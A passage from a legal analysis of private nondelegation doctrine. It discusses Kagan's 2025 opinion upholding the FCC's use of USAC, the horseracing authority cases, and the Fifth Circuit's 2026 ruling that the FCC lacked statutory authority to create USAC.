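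Both innocent explanations are plausible, but Kagan did not find that either was true. The memorandum she cited for the informal procedure dates from October 2024, almost three years after the disputed factor, so it does not establish what happened in 2021. Limited discretion is a better explanation for the revenue total than for the expense estimates, which Kagan said take considerable effort.

Kagan's objection to counting disagreements is sound. A court that required disagreement would have to decide how much was enough, and an agency could satisfy it by making pointless changes. The requirement would also penalise an agency for having a competent adviser. But Oldham had asked only that the FCC "do something to demonstrate that it applied its independent judgment", and a short written explanation of how staff had checked the figures might have satisfied him. Kagan did not explain why the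 Constitution should not require that much.

Her two answers are also in some tension. In discussing the 14-day rule, she emphasised that the FCC reviews the projections before it publishes anything, but on rubber-stamping she held that the agency's agreement is enough, however freely given. If agreement is enough, an agency that hardly looked at a private body's figures could still pass, provided it had the power to reject them.

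Kagan therefore explained who has legal authority more fully than who has influence. An adviser without authority can still have great influence, especially if the official receiving the advice has little time or no independent source of information. USAC knows more than the FCC about the day-to-day running of the programmes, and its directors mostly come from groups with money at stake. But the coal producers in *Sunshine Anthracite* also stood to gain from the prices they proposed, and the Court allowed them to advise because a public body could reject their proposals.

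The worry about USAC's influence over the contribution factor is probably overstated. USAC has almost no room to shape the revenue total, and if it overestimates expenses, later adjustments can return the excess to the carriers through a lower charge. It has more opportunity to affect the fund's cost through the payments it processes and the fraud it fails to catch, and closer review of its quarterly projections would do little about either.

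### What the dissent said about USAC

Gorsuch sided with the Fifth Circuit because he thought the power Congress had given the FCC made Section 254 unconstitutional, so he did not decide whether the FCC had given USAC too much power. No justice therefore endorsed Oldham's suspicion that USAC set the charge in practice. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined Kagan's opinion, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule.

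Gorsuch nevertheless criticised USAC. He pointed out that Congress had not expressly authorised the FCC to outsource its work, and that people from the industry and from groups that benefit from the fund held a large majority on the board. He also noted that carriers can pass a growing charge on to their customers, which gives them less reason to resist it. But he described the quarterly process more as Kagan did than as Oldham did, with the FCC approving the estimate of expenses and calculating the factor itself.

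He also listed three questions that the case did not present: whether Section 254 lets the FCC pass responsibilities to a private corporation, whether the board's conflicts of interest violate due process, and whether USAC's leaders are officers of the United States. If they are, the Constitution would restrict how the government appoints them.

### Two lawful parts and an unlawful whole

Oldham's majority opinion in the Fifth Circuit rested only on the combination of the two transfers of power. Three of the nine judges in the majority would have held each transfer unlawful by itself, and Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote separately for them.

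Oldham relied mainly on *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), a case about the body that oversees company auditors. The President could remove members of the Securities and Exchange Commission only for good cause, and the Commission could remove the board's members only for good cause. The Supreme Court had previously accepted each kind of protection, but it held that the two layers together left the President with too little control. Oldham also cited *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), in which the Court rejected protection from removal for the single director of a powerful agency. He concluded that courts must judge a programme's structure as a whole, in light of history and how the Constitution divides power.

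Oldham could find no earlier programme that combined a broad grant of the taxing power with a private body that had a financial interest in the tax. The programme in *Sunshine Anthracite* came closest, but Congress had given that commission a detailed list of costs to use in setting prices, the commission had to approve the prices expressly, and nothing suggested that it always agreed with the producers. The federal property tax of 1798 did not help the FCC either, because Congress had fixed the total and the assessors only had to value each property. Oldham thought it inconceivable that the early Treasury would have let "privately employed bounty hunters" with a stake in the revenue decide the tax rate.

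That comparison assumes the point in dispute. If USAC only estimates the cost of rules that the FCC has written, it resembles the assessors more than the bounty hunters, although its directors' financial interests still set it apart.

Oldham also argued that the two delegations undermined accountability "twice over", an argument that depends less on history. When Congress gives an agency a vague instruction, each can blame the other for the result. When the agency then brings in a private company, a third body is involved, and voters cannot remove its directors. A customer who noticed the charge on a phone bill might not know whether it came from Congress, the FCC or USAC.

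Higginson objected that the majority had invented a rule without saying how to apply it. He argued that this left unclear how much more guidance Congress had to give when an agency used private help, and which routine tasks had become too important for an agency to contract out. He pointed to the private insurers that process Medicare claims and decide some questions of local coverage. He also noted that the challengers in *Sunshine Anthracite* had attacked both the commission's power and the producers' role, and that the Supreme Court rejected each claim without asking whether the two features were unlawful together.

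Oldham answered that the Court had found no private delegation in *Sunshine Anthracite*, so there had been nothing to combine. Higginson had anticipated this reply, arguing that the Fifth Circuit had not found an unlawful private delegation either, since it had expressly left that question open. Oldham also insisted that his ruling was narrow. He said that the parties had identified no other programme with the same defects, and that Congress itself sets the payroll tax that helps to pay for Medicare. He added that Congress could save the Universal Service Fund by ratifying USAC's figures.

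### The same axis

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Consumers' Research had almost abandoned the combination theory and attacked each transfer separately. Kagan addressed the theory anyway because the Fifth Circuit had based its decision on it. She explained that both layers of protection in *Free Enterprise Fund* restricted the President's power to remove officials. Each layer made the other worse, so they worked along a single "axis".

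Kagan thought the two nondelegation doctrines prevent different things, since one stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private parties from governing. In her view, an arrangement that comes close to violating one is no more likely to violate the other. Like Higginson, she found support in *Sunshine Anthracite*. If an agency exercises only executive power and a private body only gives advice, the Constitution permits them to work together.

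Her distinction can be tested by taking away one layer in each case. Removing either set of job protections in *Free Enterprise Fund* would have given the President more control over the board. But if the FCC dismissed USAC and had its own staff prepare the projections, Section 254 would give the FCC as much discretion as before, so on this comparison the two problems are separate.

The two delegations could interact in another case. A vaguer statute leaves an agency more choices to make, and a powerful private adviser could influence more of them. Kagan's opinion deals with this mainly through its findings about USAC. USAC makes its estimates under the FCC's rules, so the FCC resolves any vagueness in "universal service," and USAC must ask the FCC when it is unsure.

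Kagan mentioned the accountability argument when describing the Fifth Circuit's reasoning but did not answer it directly. Her reply was about how the doctrines work. Oldham could say that both doctrines exist to keep power answerable to voters, so accountability is the axis they share. Kagan allowed that one could find a common axis by defining it "impossibly broadly", and she may have had accountability in mind. Her ruling that the FCC makes every decision meets part of the objection because it identifies the agency responsible for the charge, though it does not make that responsibility easier to see from a phone bill. But if public confusion were enough to make a lawful arrangement unconstitutional, courts would need some way to measure it, and Oldham did not offer one.

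## What the decision leaves open for USAC and other private bodies

The private role that Kagan approved is modest. USAC estimates what the programmes will cost under the FCC's existing, detailed subsidy rules, and the FCC decides whether to use the estimate. Some private bodies do much more for the government, and the 2025 decision barely addresses them.

The Court did not have to decide whether a private body may draft binding rules, or how free an agency must be to reject the draft. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, the commission could approve, refuse or change the prices that coal producers proposed, but Congress sometimes lets an agency refuse a private draft only if it conflicts with the statute. The Court also did not have to consider private bodies that investigate and punish people, because the lawsuit was about how the FCC sets a charge.

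Consumers' Research (2025) argued in comments on the fourth-quarter 2025 factor that when USAC, a private company, collects and spends the fund's money, it uses executive power that Article II of the Constitution gives to the President. If so, the arrangement would be unlawful even if the FCC alone set the charge. The group also took up the three questions that Gorsuch had listed as open. In its comments, it disputed the FCC's statutory authority to use USAC and claimed that the financial interests of USAC and the carriers violate due process. In its reply brief, it argued that USAC's directors and chief executive are officers of the United States.

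### Jackson's concurrence

Jackson agreed that the FCC had not given away its power, but she questioned the rule Kagan applied. She found nothing in the Constitution's text that flatly bars the government from delegating to private parties, and she cited recent scholars who find little support for such a bar in history or precedent.

No other justice joined Jackson's concurrence, which doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine is a separate doctrine at all. Kagan's majority opinion didn't need to decide that question because USAC's role satisfied the doctrine anyway, and lower courts still apply it. If Jackson is right, limits on private bodies would have to come from other rules, such as due process, the ordinary nondelegation doctrine or the requirements for appointing officers. Under due process, a court would ask whether a private body has a stake in its own decisions. USAC could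 find that test harder to pass because its board includes representatives of groups affected by the fund.

### A private regulator for horseracing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which Stewart had contrasted with USAC, has much more power. A 2020 law lets it make and enforce safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing, under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight.

| | USAC | Horseracing Authority |
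|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The FCC writes the rules, and USAC prepares estimates under them | The Authority writes the rules |
| Who can change the draft | The FCC can revise any estimate | At first nobody in government. Since an amendment in 2022, the FTC can repeal, add to or modify the rules |
| Who enforces | USAC bills carriers and audits recipients | The Authority investigates, issues subpoenas, searches, fines and sues for injunctions |
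| Who reviews | The FCC considers USAC's decisions afresh if someone appeals | The FTC can reverse a fine afterwards, but does not review a decision to seek an injunction |

In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the original arrangement for the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and Congress changed the law within weeks. When the case came back in 2024, the court accepted the way the Authority now makes rules. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits also accepted it, so all three courts agree that a private body may draft rules if the agency can rewrite them.

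Courts no longer need to decide whether a power to reject drafts on limited grounds would be enough. The 2025 decision offers some support to both sides of that question. Kagan wrote that an agency's agreement counts "regardless of how freely given", and the 2020 law also required the FTC's agreement. But she was describing an agency that agrees readily, not one that the law compels to agree. The FTC could not refuse a rule merely because it was bad, which left most of the policy choices with the Authority. The 2022 ruling therefore seems consistent with her opinion.

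### Private enforcement

The courts split over the Authority's enforcement powers. The Sixth Circuit upheld them in 2023, and a divided panel of the Eighth Circuit later agreed. In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that investigating, searching, penalising and suing are executive functions, and that the Authority was exercising them without enough supervision. Shane Pennington explains the Fifth Circuit's disagreement with the Sixth in Notice & Comment's *Fifth Circuit Review–Reviewed* (2024).

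The Sixth Circuit relied mainly on the FTC's new power over the rules. The challengers wanted the court to strike down the enforcement provisions in every application, but the judges thought this premature because the FTC could still write rules bringing every part of enforcement under its control. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had assigned the enforcement powers to the Authority, and that "a mere agency cannot alter that statutory division of labor". In its view, the FTC could regulate how the Authority conducts a search but could not take over the decision to conduct one.

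The Sixth Circuit also pointed out that the FTC can reverse a penalty. The Fifth Circuit thought this came too late. Before the FTC sees a case, the Authority can investigate a horse's owner, subpoena his records, search his premises, charge him, decide the charge and fine him.

The Fifth Circuit is right that later review cannot undo a search. Such review can cancel a fine, but by then the owner has had to hand over his records and defend himself.

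The argument about rulemaking is closer, and it depends on whether the 2022 amendment lets the FTC require the Authority to get permission before each search or lawsuit. If it does, the FTC has ultimate control but has chosen not to use it yet. Kagan's refusal to count how often the FCC overruled USAC suggests that an agency can have control without exercising it. If the amendment does not give the FTC that power, the Authority makes these decisions by itself, and nothing in Kagan's opinion supports that arrangement.

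### The horseracing cases after June 2025

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Sixth Circuit case on 24 June 2024, days before the Fifth Circuit disagreed with the Sixth. The losing side asked the justices to reconsider. On 30 June 2025, three days after the USAC decision, the justices agreed, set aside the Sixth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. United States*. They did the same with the Fifth and Eighth Circuit decisions. Such orders do not indicate which court was right.

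Both courts that have ruled since then kept their positions. On 17 December 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that the amended law gives the FTC "the final say" over how the Authority carries it out, as quoted in American Farriers Journal's *HISA Deemed Constitutional by Sixth Circuit*.

On 11 June 2026, however, the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the rulemaking provisions but struck down the enforcement provisions, as Thornton (2026) reported in *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*. The judges now used the language of the coal cases, finding in a passage quoted by the Daily Racing Form that the Authority "does not merely act 'as an aid'" to the FTC, because the FTC cannot approve, reject or modify its enforcement actions. The Eighth Circuit had not heard argument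 in its own case by late May, according to TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* (2026).

The disagreement persists partly because Kagan did not have to decide when supervision must take place. The FCC reviews USAC's estimates before they affect anyone, so the arrangement met even the Fifth Circuit's stricter standard.

Oklahoma and its allies, who lost in the Sixth Circuit, petitioned the Supreme Court on 15 May. They asked whether Congress violated the private nondelegation doctrine by giving the Authority rulemaking and law-enforcement power (Oklahoma, 2026). The Fifth Circuit's decision four weeks later restored the conflict between the courts, the usual reason the justices take a case. The Authority said it expected them to take one eventually, and the law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Off to the Races*, also thought the dispute would return to the Court.

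### The Government Corporation Control Act

A statute gives the Horseracing Authority its role, whatever the Authority's constitutional problems. Section 254 does not mention USAC, which the FCC set up in 1997 by directing the National Exchange Carrier Association, a group of telephone carriers, to create a subsidiary.

Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only under a federal law "specifically authorizing the action" (31 U.S.C. § 9102). Congress wanted to stop departments from creating corporations on their own and running public business through them, outside the usual financial controls.

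In February 1998 Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded that the FCC had exceeded its authority by having the same association create two other corporations, one for the schools and libraries programme and one for rural health care. The FCC merged both into USAC, but it still lacked a statute authorising it to have such a corporation created.

Consumers' Research raised the 1945 law in its comments on the 38.1% factor, then took the case to the Fifth Circuit. USAC was almost 28 years old by then, and challengers normally have only 60 days to contest an FCC order. The group argued that its claim was timely because each new factor relied on USAC, and the panel decided the claim on its merits.

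Clement, writing for a panel with Elrod and Oldham, held that the FCC broke the 1945 law by creating USAC and therefore exceeded its authority when it relied on USAC to set the factor. The constitutional claims remain undecided, including the one Kagan set aside about "advanced" services.

### Acting as an agency

The FCC argued that USAC has a strictly "advisory role" when it projects the fund's expenses and revenue. The Fifth Circuit panel instead considered USAC an instrumentality of the FCC, according to *What the Fifth Circuit's USAC Ruling Does, and What It Does Not* (Miner, 2026), a reading of the opinion by a school district's technology director. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (2026), a post from the law firm Wiley Rein, similarly says the panel found that the FCC had established USAC to pursue governmental objectives.

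USAC's other duties make the FCC's argument difficult. Clement noted that USAC runs the fund day to day, and that its directors sit on committees with authority to make decisions about the programmes, from handling applications to auditing recipients. A purely advisory body would do none of this. The 1945 law applies to the purpose for which an agency establishes a corporation, and the FCC did not establish USAC just to make forecasts. This weakens a reply the FCC might make, that the case concerned only the quarterly factor, for which USAC does little more than supply numbers.

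The FCC's control over USAC now counts against it, a point made by Kevin Taglang of the Benton Institute, a communications policy non-profit, and repeated by Miner. The FCC's power to appoint USAC's board, approve its budget and give it binding instructions showed in 2025 that USAC was subordinate, but in 2026 the same facts are evidence that USAC is an arm of the FCC.

The two rulings are compatible because a company can leave every decision to the FCC and still be one that the FCC had no authority to create. The constitutional question was whether USAC had taken over a decision that belongs to the government, while the statutory question is whether the FCC had permission to create a corporation to do the government's work.

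The FCC's control over USAC is only part of what makes USAC unlawful under the 1945 law. The FCC could supervise an ordinary contractor just as closely without breaking that law, as long as it had not established or acquired the contractor. Reducing its control over USAC would be a poor solution, since the FCC might then lose the constitutional argument it won in 2025.

### Three claimed sources of authority

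The FCC offered several substitutes for a statute naming USAC, and Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, list three that the panel rejected:

- The FCC has a general power to take steps that it needs to carry out its functions.
- Congress had authorised the National Exchange Carrier Association, USAC's parent, to administer Lifeline.
- Congress later used USAC for two temporary programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

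The general power is the weakest of these, because almost every agency could cite a similar power, and the word "specifically" would then have no effect. The Lifeline provision at least concerns universal service, but it permits one company to run a single programme, which hardly authorises the creation of another company to run four.

The two pandemic programmes give the FCC a better argument, because Congress plainly knew what USAC was and was content to use it. The Affordable Connectivity Program helped households pay for internet service, and the Emergency Connectivity Fund paid for connections and devices for students and library patrons.

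The panel was "loath to conclude" that Congress had "implicitly blessed" USAC as permanent administrator of the whole fund by using it for two programmes that ended in June 2024. That seems right given the wording of the 1945 law. Letting the FCC use an existing company for a particular job is different from authorising the FCC to create it, and it is hard to call approval specific if a court has to infer it. The pandemic laws may even weaken the FCC's case, since they show that Congress can mention USAC by name when it wants to.

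### The remedy

Courts sometimes send a faulty decision back to an agency but leave it in force, usually because the agency can probably fix the fault. The panel refused to do this because, it reasoned, the FCC had adopted USAC's projections "in toto" and could not fix the fault. It set aside the 38.1% factor and returned the matter to the FCC.

"In toto" slightly overstates USAC's part, because FCC staff had told it to apply $100 million of unused E-Rate money to that quarter's costs. The FCC may also have some recourse, since its own staff could add up the carriers' revenue reports and make a fresh estimate of expenses, though that would not give USAC the legal basis it lacks.

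The court did not order refunds or tell USAC to stop processing applications or paying invoices. Miner therefore considers the ruling narrower than the headlines suggested, while the Wiley Rein post calls it "an existential threat to both USAC and the Fund itself". Miner's description fits the judgment, which covers one quarter that is long over, but the reasoning poses a larger threat. The FCC has used USAC's projections for every factor since, and Lide and Stokes see no reason why the same argument would not defeat those too. Consumers' Research has already challenged each factor, in cases that were on hold while the panel considered this case.

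### The requests for rehearing

On 30 November 2026 the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. NTCA, a trade group for rural broadband providers, and consumer advocacy groups filed their own requests, according to *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC warned that the fund could face immediate disruption once the court issues its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect.

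The ruling had not taken effect by early December. Neenan reported on 1 December that the mandate was due the following week, but under the federal appellate rules, a timely rehearing request normally delays the mandate until seven days after the court denies the request. The FCC filed its request on time, because the 45-day period that began on 15 October ended on a Sunday and the FCC filed the next day. Unless the judges order otherwise, the panel's decision should have no legal force while they consider the request.
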